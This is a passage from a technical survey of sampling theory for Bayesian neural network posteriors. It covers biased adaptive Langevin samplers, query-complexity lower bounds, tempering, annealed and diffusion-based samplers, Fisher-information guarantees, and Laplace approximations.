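A density ρ is stationary when the flow it produces is zero, which means (Gρ)′ = −V′·Gρ. So Gρ is proportional to exp(−V), and ρ is the posterior divided by G. Adding G′ to the drift restores the posterior, but computing G′ requires second derivatives of the loss, which roughly doubles the time and memory needed for each step.

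The designers of these samplers argued that they could drop the correction. The moving average gives the current gradient a weight of only 1 − α, with α typically just below 1, so G seems to depend very little on the current position. Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2025), in *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, found the flaw in this argument. As the step size shrinks, the chain barely moves during the averaging window, so the average is just the squared gradient at the current position. G then depends on position as strongly as ever, while the correction term is too small by a factor of 1 − α. The sampler converges to

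posterior × G^(−α)

For a standard Gaussian target, the gradient at θ has size |θ|, so G is about 1/|θ|. With α = 0.9, pSGLD should therefore sample from a density proportional to |θ|^0.9 · exp(−θ²/2). This density is almost zero at θ = 0, where the target has its peak, and its variance is 1.9 instead of 1. Rensmeyer and Niggemann ran pSGLD for ten million steps with a step size of 0.0001 and the exact gradient, and the samples matched the predicted density. An Adam-like sampler that adds an adaptive term to the drift has the opposite bias. With the settings they tested, it samples from a density proportional to exp(−θ²/2 − |θ|), which is too sharply peaked.

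This failure is worse than SGLD's bias because a smaller step size or a larger minibatch doesn't reduce it. Larger steps can reduce it, because G then averages over a wider stretch of the chain's path and varies less. This may be why RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD came out best in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark. For pSGLD and its relatives, Rensmeyer and Niggemann show that dividing the correction by 1 − α restores the right limit, but this requires computing the second derivatives after all. They doubt that any locally adaptive sampler could avoid computing them.

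Rajpal and colleagues avoid the derivative of G by using a single step size for all network weights, which shrinks where the gradient is large. They count each sample in proportion to the step size at which the chain produced it, which cancels the effect of the chain's varying speed. On MNIST with a Gaussian prior over the weights, the method did no better than SGLD. With a prior that favours sparse weights and makes the posterior sharply curved in places, it reduced the negative log-likelihood on test images from 0.086 to 0.080. It also kept working at an average step size of 0.5, where SGLD became unstable. The proof that the weighted averages are correct still assumes a finite L.

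## Worst-case lower bounds and the structured targets that escape them

The failures described so far belong to particular samplers, so a better algorithm might avoid them. Lower bounds on query complexity apply to every algorithm that learns about V only through queries. At each step, the algorithm chooses a point, receives the values of V and ∇V there, and uses them to choose the next point, with unlimited computation between queries. The query complexity of a class of targets is the number of queries that the best algorithm needs on the hardest target in the class. OpenAI's bound for well-conditioned log-concave targets is one such result. Without convexity, the query complexity can grow exponentially with the dimension.

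### A bump that few queries can find

He and Zhang (2025), in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*, considered algorithms that know only two things about the target: V is log-smooth with constant L, and |w|² averages at most M. They proved that reaching a total variation error of ε on every such target takes at least

(LM/(dε))^(c·d)

queries for some constant c > 0. The ratio LM/d is 1 for a round Gaussian and larger for targets that are rougher or more spread out. The proof hides a small bump of probability:

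1. Start from a Gaussian and flatten its density into a low plateau in a ring far from the origin, at a distance of about √(M/ε). The plateau has a total mass below ε.
2. Pick a small ball on the plateau and raise the density inside it until the ball holds an extra mass of 9ε. Because V can only bend at rate L, the ball's radius must be at least of order √((d/L)·log(LM/(dε))).
3. Count how many disjoint balls of this size fit in the ring. The number n grows exponentially with d.

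Each ball gives a different target, and all of these targets have the same V outside their own balls, so a query gives no information about the bump unless it lands in the ball that contains it. With probability above 1 − 2ε/3, an algorithm that makes fewer than εn/4 queries misses both balls in some pair. It then produces the same output for two targets that are more than 4ε apart, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

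The plateau improves on earlier constructions, which put the bump on the tail of a Gaussian. The density in the tail is so low that V has to drop much further to create the same mass. This larger drop requires a larger ball, so fewer balls fit.

With 100 weights, ε = 0.01 and LM = 10d, He and Zhang's formula gives about 10³⁵ queries. The construction respects the limits L and M only up to constant factors, so this number is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem. For a posterior about as spread out as a standard Gaussian prior, M is about d and the base of the power in the formula is about L/ε, which grows with the amount of data.

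The exponent cannot be much larger, because He and Zhang also give an algorithm that needs (LM/(dε))^(O(d)) queries. It evaluates V on a grid to estimate its minimum and the normalising constant, caps V where the density is negligible, and runs a Langevin algorithm on the capped V. When LM is of order d, the number of queries is exponential in d, whereas finding a point where V is within 1 of its minimum takes at least (α·LM)^(d/2) queries for a constant α. Optimisation is harder here because a sampler can miss a deep minimum that holds almost no mass and still be accurate.

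Zhou and Suzuki used a similar construction to prove the lower bound proportional to κ under a log-Sobolev inequality. They hid a constant fraction of the mass in narrow cones of directions. The bound holds even if the algorithm starts from a known Gaussian whose density is never more than four times the target's.

### How large the non-convex region can be

Cheng and colleagues' step count for ULA had a factor exponential in LR², where R measures the size of the non-convex region. Chak (2026), in *On theoretical guarantees and a blessing of dimensionality for nonconvex sampling*, found that other algorithms can avoid this factor if R is small compared with √d. The assumptions are that the curvature of V is at most L in absolute value everywhere and at least m outside a ball of radius R, and that the gradient vanishes at the centre of the ball. There are two thresholds:

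- If 7√L·R·(1 + L/m)^(3/2) ≤ √(d − 1), the cost is polynomial in all the parameters.
- If √L·R ≥ 208·√(d·log(1 + L/m)) and L/m is large enough, some targets require a number of queries exponential in d.

The polynomial method has three steps:

1. Set a threshold V(0) + LR²/2, which is at least as high as V anywhere in the ball. Replace V by a constant wherever it lies below the threshold, with a smooth join. This erases every valley and barrier inside the ball, and the flattened target is log-concave.
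2. Draw samples from the flattened target with a Langevin-type algorithm.
3. Average over the samples, weighting each one by the ratio of the true density to the flattened density.

Weighting samples usually fails in high dimensions because a few samples receive nearly all the weight. It works here because the ball holds almost none of the probability mass. For a network with a million parameters, L = 1 and m = ½, the condition allows R up to about 27, but the root-mean-square distance of the samples from the origin is at least √(d/L) = 1,000. For a quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error from N independent samples of the flattened target is then at most 104/N. Cheng and colleagues' exponential factor would be about 10⁴⁹² for the same LR².

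Chak's hard targets combine a wide Gaussian at the origin with a narrow one at a distance of order √d in an unknown direction. The number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with the dimension d. The theorem rules out accurate answers from fewer than about 50 queries in 100 dimensions, or fewer than about 10³² in 1,000 dimensions.

Each target in a second hard family has a single minimum and satisfies the dissipativity condition w·∇V ≥ m|w|² everywhere. The potential rises slowly inside a cone around an unknown direction and at least 16 times faster elsewhere, so the cone holds at least half the probability mass. In 1,000 dimensions the lower bound is about 4 × 10¹⁰ queries. Dissipativity, which Raginsky and colleagues assumed for SGLD, therefore cannot by itself give a polynomial upper bound, even for a unimodal target.

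Chak also applied the flattening method to classification networks with a Gaussian prior and bounded activations, such as tanh, in the units that feed the output layer. If the prior adds α|w|² to the potential, the weights in step 3 are well behaved when a network with layers of equal width has more than roughly 109/α hidden units. For a standard Gaussian prior, α is ½, so the network needs about 220 hidden units.

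This result is much weaker than it appears, because the flattened target need not be log-concave for a network, and Chak notes that it is uncertain whether any algorithm can sample it in polynomial time. The result also sets the inverse temperature to 1/N, so the data have little influence. At the ordinary inverse temperature of 1, with 1,000 training examples and 100 units feeding the output layer, the same conditions would require more than 4 × 10¹⁰ weights.

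### Tempering

Some targets with distant modes escape the lower bounds because their modes have a simple common structure. Simulated tempering makes use of this by letting the sampler spend part of its time on flattened versions of the target. One chooses a ladder of inverse temperatures β_1 < … < β_T = 1, where level i has the density exp(−β_i·V), up to a constant. Here β multiplies the whole potential, including the prior term. The chain's state consists of a position and a level, and each iteration does one of two things:

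- It moves the position with a step of Langevin or another local sampler that targets the current level.
- It proposes a different level for the same position and accepts or rejects the proposal with a Metropolis rule. The rule uses rough estimates of each level's normalising constant.

The user keeps the positions recorded at level T. The chain can cross between modes at low β, where the barriers are small, and then return to β = 1 in a different mode.

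*Beyond Log-concavity* (Ge, Lee and Risteski, 2017) proves a polynomial running time for sampling from mixtures of Gaussians with the same covariance σ²I. The algorithm uses only V and its gradient and is not given the centres. The bound is polynomial in d, 1/ε, 1/σ², the largest distance D of a centre from the origin, and the inverse of the smallest mixture weight. The result also covers densities that are within a factor e^Δ of such a mixture and have similar derivatives, but the running time then grows polynomially in e^Δ.

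*Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (Quan Zhou, 2025) extended this to shifted copies of any strongly log-concave and log-smooth component. With random-walk Metropolis position moves and the other parameters fixed, about d²·log²D·log(1/ε) iterations are enough. The ladder starts at β_1 = 1/(4LD²), where a barrier of height LD²/2 shrinks to 1/8, and each later β is 1 + m/(L√d) times the previous one. For Gaussian components in 10,000 dimensions with L = 1 and D = 100, this takes about 1,070 levels. Zhou also proved that the ladder cannot be much shorter in general.

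All these theorems require the modes to have the same shape. Ge and colleagues give an example of two Gaussians, with covariances that differ by a constant factor, on which simulated tempering takes exponential time. This happens because raising a density to the power β changes the relative mass of its modes. In d dimensions, the mass of a Gaussian mode with standard deviation s changes in proportion to s^(d(1−β)). Suppose two distant modes in 100 dimensions have equal mass at β = 1 and standard deviations 1 and 2. At β = ½, the wide mode has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times the mass of the narrow one. The chain can move easily between the modes only at values of β where it almost never visits the narrow one.

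Network posteriors may well have this problem, because their low-loss regions can differ in local learning coefficient. Suppose one region has a summed loss that is lower by 100 over 10,000 examples, but an LLC that is higher by 10. To leading order, if β scales only the loss, the ratio of its mass to the other region's is

exp(100β) · (10,000β)^(−10)

The lower-loss region has about 2,700 times the mass of the other region at β = 1, but only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ times its mass at β = ½. A tempered chain would therefore rarely enter the lower-loss region at the temperatures where crossing between the regions is easy.

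Tempering solves the toy network's problem because the two valleys are mirror images and so have equal mass at every tempering level. Scaling only the loss term from A = 100 to A = 10 reduces the mean crossing time from 6 × 10²⁰ to 66.

However, tempering the likelihood does not remove entropic barriers. In the earlier example on a sphere, the likelihood is higher in the low-mass band than at the equator, so reducing β makes the band's share of the mass even smaller. Changing the temperature level does not change the chain's position, so the tempered chain must still cross the band, and the earlier bound on the waiting time still holds.

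Son (2026), in *Rapid convergence of tempering chains to multimodal Gibbs measures*, proved that with suitable ladders, the convergence rate shrinks at most like ε¹¹ for parallel tempering and ε¹² for simulated tempering as the target temperature ε falls, instead of exponentially in 1/ε. For a posterior, ε corresponds to 1/N, so ten times as much data would reduce the guaranteed rate by a factor of up to 10¹¹ or 10¹². This bound is polynomial but not useful in practice.

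### Annealed Langevin

Annealing moves through a sequence of distributions once, from an easy one to the target, and never returns. In annealed Langevin dynamics, one chooses a path of distributions π_θ, with θ running from 0 to 1, draws a point from π_0, and runs the diffusion

dX = ∇log π_{t/T}(X) dt + √2 dB

for a total time T. The practical algorithm takes discrete steps.

Guo, Tao and Chen (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo for Non-log-concave Sampling*, proved a bound for it that needs neither log-concavity nor an isoperimetric inequality. The bound depends on the action 𝒜 of the path, which is the integral over θ of its squared speed in 2-Wasserstein distance. The proof compares the diffusion with an ideal process that follows the path exactly. The two differ by an extra drift that carries the mass along the path. Traversing the path over a time T makes the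 extra drift T times smaller, and its total contribution to the KL divergence of the target from the output is at most 𝒜/(4T). After discretisation, a KL divergence of ε² takes about

d·L²·𝒜²/ε⁶

gradient evaluations. The action is at least the squared W2 distance between the two ends of the path. With d = 1,000, L = 10, ε = 0.1 and an action of 1,000, the count is about 10¹⁷ if all hidden constants are 1.

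The action can be small even when isoperimetric constants are huge. Guo and colleagues bound the action of the path that gradually adds Gaussian noise to a mixture of Gaussians. Their bound does not depend on the number, weights or positions of the components, while the log-Sobolev constant can grow exponentially with the distance between them. But an algorithm that knows only V cannot directly compute the gradients along this path. The gradients along a tempering path are easy to compute, but its action may be very large. If mass has to move from a wide mode to a distant narrow one, it must cross a region with hardly any density, and it must move extremely fast there.

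The theorem assumes little more than smoothness, so He and Zhang's hidden-bump targets satisfy its conditions. Any method that builds a path from few evaluations of V must therefore produce a path with exponentially large action for some of these targets. A useful step count for a network posterior would require a bound on the action, and nobody has proved one.

### Diffusion-based samplers

Diffusion models, which generate images, also use a path of noisy distributions. The process dX = −X dt + √2 dB gradually turns any distribution into a standard Gaussian. Reversing it requires the gradient of the log-density of every intermediate distribution. Generative models learn these gradients from many examples, but a sampler that has only V must estimate them another way, for example by averaging over auxiliary samples.

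He, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Improved sampling algorithms and functional inequalities for non-log-concave distributions*, proved that sampling takes a polynomial number of queries if every distribution along the noising path is log-smooth with the same constant L. Their algorithm does not reverse the path step by step:

1. Draw a very noisy observation of an unknown target sample. With enough noise, its distribution is almost exactly a known Gaussian, so this is easy.
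2. Take as the new target the distribution of the sample given that observation, which is the original density times a broad Gaussian factor.
3. Repeatedly add a small amount of noise to the current point, then draw a new point given the noisy one. With little enough noise, the distribution in the second half of this step is strongly log-concave, so rejection sampling can handle it.

The number of queries is a polynomial in L and d times

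((Ld + M)/ε²)^(O(L+1))

For constant L, this is polynomial in d, which improves on an earlier bound that grew faster than any polynomial. But the exponent contains L, which for a posterior grows with the number of training examples. With L = 10, d = M = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the factor is about 10⁶⁶ even if the hidden constant in the exponent is 1.

Smoothness along the whole path is a much stronger assumption than smoothness of the target. He and Zhang constructed smooth targets whose noisy versions have curvature of order d or more. He and colleagues report that several researchers consider smoothness along the path hard to verify.

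### Whether network posteriors are hard cases

The lower bounds show that each algorithm fails on some target, but that target need not be a network posterior. Chak notes more generally that the theorem does not imply failure on any particular target, and that it does not apply when the user chooses the algorithm or its starting point with accurate prior knowledge of the target.

Two properties of networks weaken the inference further. First, the user knows the architecture and the data, so an algorithm with unlimited computation could work out the whole posterior without querying V. Only a lower bound on running time can therefore show that sampling is hard for a known network. Second, with an activation such as tanh, V is analytic, so its values in any small region determine it everywhere. An analytic function cannot be changed only inside one ball, so He and Zhang's targets are not posteriors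 of tanh networks. A network could still have a region whose effect elsewhere is too weak for a sampler to detect. The closest known case is the specialised solutions in the teacher–student experiments, which HMC failed to reach from a random start.

The positive theorems don't transfer easily either. The toy network violates a condition of each one:

| Guarantee | What it assumes about the target | Where the toy network fails |
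|---|---|---|
| Flattening | V is strongly convex outside a ball | The curvature across the diagonal goes to minus infinity far out |
| Simulated tempering | The modes are shifted copies of one log-concave component | Each valley is bent, and one is the mirror image of the other |
| Annealed Langevin | V has a finite L and the path has a small action | There is no finite L |
| Diffusion-based sampling | Every noisy version has the same finite L | There is no finite L even before adding noise |

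These failures don't necessarily make sampling hard, as tempering on the toy network shows. For larger networks, nobody has verified any of these assumptions with constants that would give a useful bound.

Few hardness results concern weight posteriors directly, but one follows from the difficulty of learning networks. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) considers networks with one hidden layer and weights drawn at random from a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian. It shows that no efficient algorithm can learn most of these networks from examples for every distribution of the inputs, assuming that no efficient algorithm can reliably certify that random logical formulas have no solution.

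A fast posterior sampler would contradict this. Suppose a teacher network's weights are drawn from the prior, and its labels contain the noise that the likelihood assumes. If the labels are noiseless, the learner can add the noise. Given the data, the teacher's weights and a posterior sample are then independent draws from the posterior. The expected squared difference between their outputs on a new input is twice the error of the best possible prediction, the posterior mean. This error becomes small once there are many more examples than weights, so an efficient posterior sampler could be used to learn the teacher efficiently.

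This argument limits running time, so it applies even to algorithms that make full use of the data and the architecture. It also applies when the prior is exactly right. But the learning result is for a worst-case input distribution, and it leaves open whether images or text resemble that distribution.

Other hardness results for "posterior sampling" concern the posterior over an image or signal given noisy measurements of it, with a generative model as the prior. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute and hard to invert. The prior is uniform over pairs (s, f(s)), and the measurement reveals f(s). Sampling from this prior is easy, but a posterior sample would reveal s and so invert f. *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the difficulty of sampling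 Ising models, which describe interacting magnetic spins, and extends it to smooth priors. Neither result directly concerns distributions over network weights.

*Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025) revisits the one-way function example and supposes that the sampler also has a rough estimate within distance 1/3 of the true point. That estimate identifies the right pair (s, f(s)), which leaves only a Gaussian to sample from. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) observes that local guarantees do not combine into an accurate global guarantee in KL divergence. Ordinary training of a network finds a point in one low-loss region but does not determine how much of the posterior mass that region holds.

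## Approximate stationarity: a weaker meaning of convergence

Optimisation has the same difficulty with non-convex functions. Finding the global minimum of a smooth function can take exponentially many steps, so researchers usually prove only that an algorithm reaches a point with a small gradient. If the gradient is Lipschitz, gradient descent finds a point with |∇F| ≤ ε in about 1/ε² steps, and no method does better in high dimension. The point may be a poor local minimum or a saddle, but the guarantee holds for every smooth function.

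Sampling now has a counterpart to approximate stationarity in optimization. It can be reached in polynomially many steps even for targets that take exponentially many queries to sample accurately, because it is a weaker requirement on the sampler's output.

### Fisher information as a squared gradient

The counterpart of the squared gradient is the relative Fisher information FI(ρ‖π) from the log-Sobolev inequality, the average of |∇log(ρ/π)|² under ρ.

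In 1998 Richard Jordan, David Kinderlehrer and Felix Otto showed that the Langevin diffusion performs gradient descent on the KL divergence in the space of probability distributions with the 2-Wasserstein distance. FI is the squared length of the gradient in that space. *Towards a Theory of Non-Log-Concave Sampling* (Balasubramanian, Chewi and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed small FI as the goal for targets without useful isoperimetric constants.

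The diffusion reaches this goal on any target. Its KL divergence falls at a rate equal to FI, so the integral of FI from time 0 to T is the total fall in KL. This cannot exceed the starting value KL_0, because KL is never negative. Hence

(1/T) ∫ FI(ρ_t‖π) dt ≤ KL_0/T

FI is convex in ρ, so the same bound holds for the average of the distributions ρ_t. Stopping the diffusion at a random time between 0 and T gives a sample from that average. If the KL divergence starts at 100, the average's FI is at most 0.1 after 1,000 time units, however many valleys V has.

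If FI is exactly zero, ρ equals π, so sampling has no false stationary points. But some distributions far from π have extremely small FI.

### Averaged ULA

Balasubramanian and colleagues proved a similar bound for ULA, assuming only that V is log-smooth with constant L. After N steps of size h ≤ 1/(6L), the averaged distribution satisfies

FI ≤ 2·KL_0/(Nh) + 8L²dh

The last term comes from holding the gradient fixed during each step. That error depends on how large the gradient is where the chain happens to be, which other proofs control with assumptions about the tails. Here the proof uses the fact that |∇V|² averages at most FI + 2dL under any distribution, so it can absorb most of the error into the quantity it is bounding. With the best step size, FI falls below ε² after about

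64·L²·d·KL_0/ε⁴

steps. To draw from the averaged distribution, the user picks a random time, runs ULA to the last full step before it, and finishes with one shortened step.

In the earlier log-concave example, with 100 weights, m = 1 and L = 10, a narrow Gaussian start has a KL divergence of at most about 115. An FI of 1 guarantees a KL divergence of at most ½. The formula gives about 74 million steps, compared with two million from Vempala and Wibisono's theorem, which uses the log-Sobolev inequality.

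Minibatch gradients add a term to the bound equal to eight times the variance of the gradient error. A smaller step does not reduce this term, so the minibatch has to grow as the tolerance shrinks. Balasubramanian and colleagues also analyse a variant that keeps a running gradient estimate, corrects it with one example per step, and occasionally recomputes it from all the data. This variant requires every example's loss to be smooth, but it does not require bounded variance.

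### The proximal sampler

In May 2026 Chewi and Wibisono reduced the ε⁴ to ε² with an algorithm called the proximal sampler. It alternates between two steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise of variance h to the current point x, which gives y.
2. Draw a new x from the density proportional to exp(−V(x) − |x − y|²/(2h)).

These are alternating draws from a joint distribution of x and y in which x has distribution π, so with exact draws the algorithm has no bias at any h. The second step is easy if h is small enough. With h = 1/(2L), the quadratic term adds curvature 2L in every direction, while V contributes between −L and L. The density to sample is therefore strongly log-concave with a condition number of at most 3, even if V is far from convex. If step 2 is exact, the average of the distributions after 1, 2, …, K rounds satisfies

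FI ≤ (8/3)·L·KL_0/K

In the example with 100 weights, an FI of 1 takes about 3,100 rounds.

Each round requires one run of a log-concave sampler and a convex optimisation to find the mode. The sampler's small errors can matter because a density can be close to its target in Rényi divergence and still have steep ripples that make FI large. Chewi and Wibisono smooth out the ripples by adding a little Gaussian noise to each draw.

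| Method | Queries for FI ≤ ε², up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Averaged ULA | L²·d·KL_0/ε⁴ |
| Proximal sampler, step 2 by rejection sampling | L·d·KL_0/ε² |
| Proximal sampler, step 2 by a log-concave sampler | L·d^(1/2)·KL_0/ε² |
| The same, with the faster sampler of August 2026 | L·d^(1/3)·KL_0/ε² |

The last row comes from using the exact simulation method of Chen and colleagues directly in Chewi and Wibisono's reduction. Any faster log-concave sampler with a similar accuracy guarantee would improve this result again.

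Conversely, an algorithm with a better power of d in this table would give a log-concave sampler with the same power. On a strongly log-concave target with constant m, one could run the algorithm until FI is at most m·KL_0, which by the log-Sobolev inequality halves the KL divergence, and then restart it from the result. Each halving takes the same amount of computation up to logarithmic factors, so the repeated runs keep that power of d.

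The dependence on ε is nearly optimal. *Fisher information lower bounds for sampling* (Chewi, Gerber and colleagues, 2022) proves that any algorithm needs about 1/ε² queries on some log-smooth target, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε. The hard targets in the proof again contain a hidden bump of probability. Because of this bound, an accept/reject step cannot reduce the query count to powers of log(1/ε), as it does for log-concave targets.

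### Two Gaussians with the wrong weights

An example adapted from Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrates how weak the guarantee is. Let the target π be an equal mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 and means −5 and 5. Let the sampler's distribution ρ have the same two components with weights 0.9 and 0.1. Then:

- The total variation distance is 0.4.
- The KL divergence is 0.37.
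- The relative Fisher information is about 0.000009.

The ratio ρ/π is almost exactly 1.8 around the left peak and 0.2 around the right one, and it changes only near 0, where there is hardly any probability.

A tolerance below 0.000009 would exclude this ρ, but from a starting KL divergence of 1, the diffusion's bound falls that low only after about 110,000 time units. That is comparable to the mean time to cross from one peak to the other, which is roughly 200,000. The bound falls quickly only to tolerances too loose to rule out the wrong weights on the peaks.

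The same happens in the toy network if we smoothly fade out one valley of its posterior across the saddle. With the best choice of fade, FI is about 4 divided by the mean crossing time, so FI is 0.0006 at A = 20 and 4 × 10⁻⁸ at A = 40. The total variation distance between the faded distribution and the posterior is about ½ in both cases.

A large tolerance guarantees even less. For a target proportional to exp(−βF), where ∇F has Lipschitz constant 1, Chewi and colleagues showed that reaching an FI of order βd is equivalent to finding a point where the gradient of F is at most about √(d/β). A narrow Gaussian centred on any such point achieves an FI of this order, and the point may be a saddle. In the toy network at A = 20, a Gaussian of variance 1/20 centred on the origin has an FI of about 73, although the posterior density at the origin is about a ten-thousandth of its peak value. FI has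 to be far below the curvature times the dimension to guarantee much about the shape of the samples.

### Right shape within regions, wrong weights between them

Between these extremes, small FI means that the samples have the right shape locally. Niles-Weed (2026), in *Reweighted information inequalities*, proved this for any target that is a mixture of components π_i with weights w_i, provided each component satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant at most C. Then some mixture π̃ of the same components, possibly with different weights, satisfies

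KL(ρ‖π̃) ≤ (C/2)·FI(ρ‖π)

For Gaussian components with identity covariance, C = 1 regardless of their number, positions or dimension. An FI of 0.01 therefore means the samples are within a KL divergence of 0.005 of a reweighted mixture, even if the log-Sobolev constant of the whole target is extremely large.

To prove this, we label each sample x from ρ with a component, choosing component i with probability w_i·π_i(x)/π(x). λ_i is the share of samples with label i, and ρ_i is their distribution. The ratio ρ_i/π_i is then a constant multiple of ρ/π, so their logarithms have the same gradient, and FI(ρ‖π) equals the average of the FI(ρ_i‖π_i) with weights λ_i. Each component's log-Sobolev inequality bounds KL(ρ_i‖π_i) in terms of FI(ρ_i‖π_i), and the mixture of the π_i with weights λ_i is the required π̃.

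Niles-Weed also bounds how fast this happens. Under the diffusion, the KL divergence to the nearest reweighted mixture decays like exp(−2t/C), up to a term that stays negligible while hardly any mass moves between components. In the two-Gaussian example, the samples have the right local shape within a few time units.

Network posteriors do not come as mixtures with known components. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Conditional Mixing of MCMC Algorithms for Non-log-concave Distributions*, need only a region S of the weight space on which the restricted target π_S satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with a constant C_S. If FI is small, either the sampler puts little mass in S or its samples inside S have nearly the right distribution. The underlying inequality is

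ρ(S) · KL(ρ_S‖π_S) ≤ (C_S/2) · FI(ρ‖π)

With C_S = 1 and an FI of 0.0001, the KL divergence within a region that holds a tenth of the samples is at most 0.0005. A region that the sampler never enters satisfies the inequality trivially, however much of the posterior mass it holds.

*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* adds a second guarantee to limit the error in the weights. The sampler's output has small FI relative to the true posterior and is also close in KL divergence to the posterior under a slightly blurred prior. The theorem assumes that the negative log-likelihood is smooth and convex, which fails for network weights.

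### What it would give for a network

For a network posterior, a small FI would certify local mixing. Within each well-connected region where the chain spends a fair share of its time, the samples would have about the right distribution, but the chain could still divide its time wrongly between regions. This does no harm if the regions are copies of the same network, but it matters in the teacher–student experiments, where HMC stayed on a plateau while the specialised solution held nearly all the posterior mass. The distribution on the plateau would probably still have small FI, because a distribution that the Langevin diffusion barely changes for a very long time must have small FI for most of that time.

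If the chain starts from a draw of the prior and the loss is non-negative, the starting KL divergence, KL_0, is at most the summed loss averaged over the prior. In the toy network this average is A, so at A = 20 the diffusion's average FI is at most 0.02 after 1,000 time units. For a classifier with 50,000 training examples and an average loss of 3 per example under the prior, KL_0 is at most 150,000. If each example's loss also had curvature between −1 and 1, L would be about 50,000, and the proximal sampler with exact draws would reach an FI of 0.1 in about 2 × 10¹¹ rounds. That is far too many to run, but the number of rounds grows only as the square of the number of examples, compared with exp(N) under Holley and Stroock's rule.

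The step counts for ULA and the proximal sampler still assume log-smoothness, and networks with two or more layers generally have no finite smoothness constant L. The diffusion's own bound does not need L, so the gap lies in the discretisation. Sahin, Kaya and colleagues narrowed it in October 2026 with *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*. They let the curvature grow with the size of the gradient, up to linearly, and shorten ULA's steps where the gradient is large. Their condition covers some potentials that grow faster than quadratically, including polynomial double wells. They also used a version for noisy gradients to sample the small set of weights adjusted in fine-tuning language models, and it matched or beat the leading alternatives in accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

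The toy network violates this condition too. At the point (t, 1/t) on the valley floor, the loss term has zero gradient, so the gradient of V has size only about t, while the curvature across the valley is about A·t². Far along the floor, the gradient is therefore too small to indicate how steep the valley walls have become.

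## Unimodal analysis as a proxy: sampling around one trained network

Nobody has a useful bound on how many steps a sampler needs to converge to a whole network posterior, so practitioners borrow theory for unimodal distributions. They start at weights w\* found by ordinary training and treat the posterior nearby as a single well-behaved mode. Some approximate the posterior there with a Gaussian, and others run SGLD with an extra term that pulls the weights back towards w\*.

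### A Gaussian at the trained weights

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on w\*, whose covariance is the inverse of H, the Hessian of V at w\*. Sampling from this Gaussian requires no Markov chain. But H must be positive definite, and *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes that a deep network's Hessian usually has negative eigenvalues. Many users therefore replace H with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the second derivatives of the network's outputs and has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) warns that regularising H to make it usable can introduce biases.

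Even with a valid H, Laplace samples can fit the data badly. In the toy network, many of them land on the valley walls because the valley floor bends away from the Gaussian. At A = 1000, the posterior slopes w1·w2 scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, while the Laplace slopes average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The summed loss of the Laplace samples averages about 94, compared with ½ under the posterior. The misfit grows with more data.

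*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes this severe underfitting as a known defect and explains the usual remedy, the linearised Laplace approximation, which keeps the Gaussian over the weights but predicts with the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around w\*. In the toy network, moving along the floor then doesn't change the output, and the standard deviation of the slope is exactly 1/√A, which is very nearly correct. The method works by replacing the network with a model that is linear in its weights, for which a Gaussian posterior is correct.

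*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a systematic 2021 comparison by Erik Daxberger and colleagues in which the versions that take the least computation often predicted as well as more faithful ones, or better. These versions keep only the diagonal of H or treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The last-layer version fixes the earlier layers, so with a Gaussian prior the potential is convex in the remaining weights for both squared error and cross-entropy. The clean rates therefore apply to that restricted posterior, but it describes only the uncertainty about one layer.

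### Step sizes from a single peak

The usual step size for a log-concave target is about 1/L. When a network has no finite L, a natural substitute is one over the largest curvature at w\*. In the toy network at A = 20, this gives h = 1/38, but a step of that size is unstable over about 15% of the valley's mass because the walls there are too steep.

A better way to choose the step size is to check the chain's numerical errors. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) recommends computing the probability that MALA would accept a step, for perhaps one step in twenty, and choosing a step size at which this probability averages 0.9 to 0.95. SGLD still takes every step, so the probability is only a warning of numerical error. It gives no information about regions that the chain has not visited.

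They also found with deep linear networks that a good step size does not carry over from one model to another. They state the step size as ε = 2h, the variance of the noise added to each weight per step. They reduced ε from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for networks of about a thousand weights to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for networks of 100 million, and ran five times as many steps on the larger networks. Even among networks of similar size, the same ε gave widely varying acceptance probabilities.

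### Log-concave surrogates

A third approach leaves the posterior unchanged near a good starting point and modifies it elsewhere to make it log-concave everywhere. Nickl and Wang (2020), in *On polynomial-time computation of high-dimensional posterior measures by Langevin-type algorithms*, proved that this works for a class of nonlinear regression problems. Their main example is recovering an unknown function in a Schrödinger equation from N noisy measurements of the solution. The function has D unknown coefficients and a d-dimensional domain.

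The surrogate agrees with the true log-likelihood near the start and continues it outwards with a strongly concave function. A Langevin algorithm run on the surrogate needs a number of steps polynomial in D, N and the required precision. The proof needs the following conditions:

- The start must lie within 1/(8·log N·D^(4/d)) of the true coefficients. With 10,000 measurements, ten coefficients and a two-dimensional domain, this distance is about 0.0001.
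- In a small ball around the truth, the log-likelihood must curve downwards in every direction by at least a constant times N·D^(−4/d).
- The posterior's highest point must also lie close to the truth. The surrogate then has the same highest point.
- The true posterior must have nearly all its mass in the region where the two agree. Otherwise, accurate samples from the surrogate would be inaccurate samples from the posterior.

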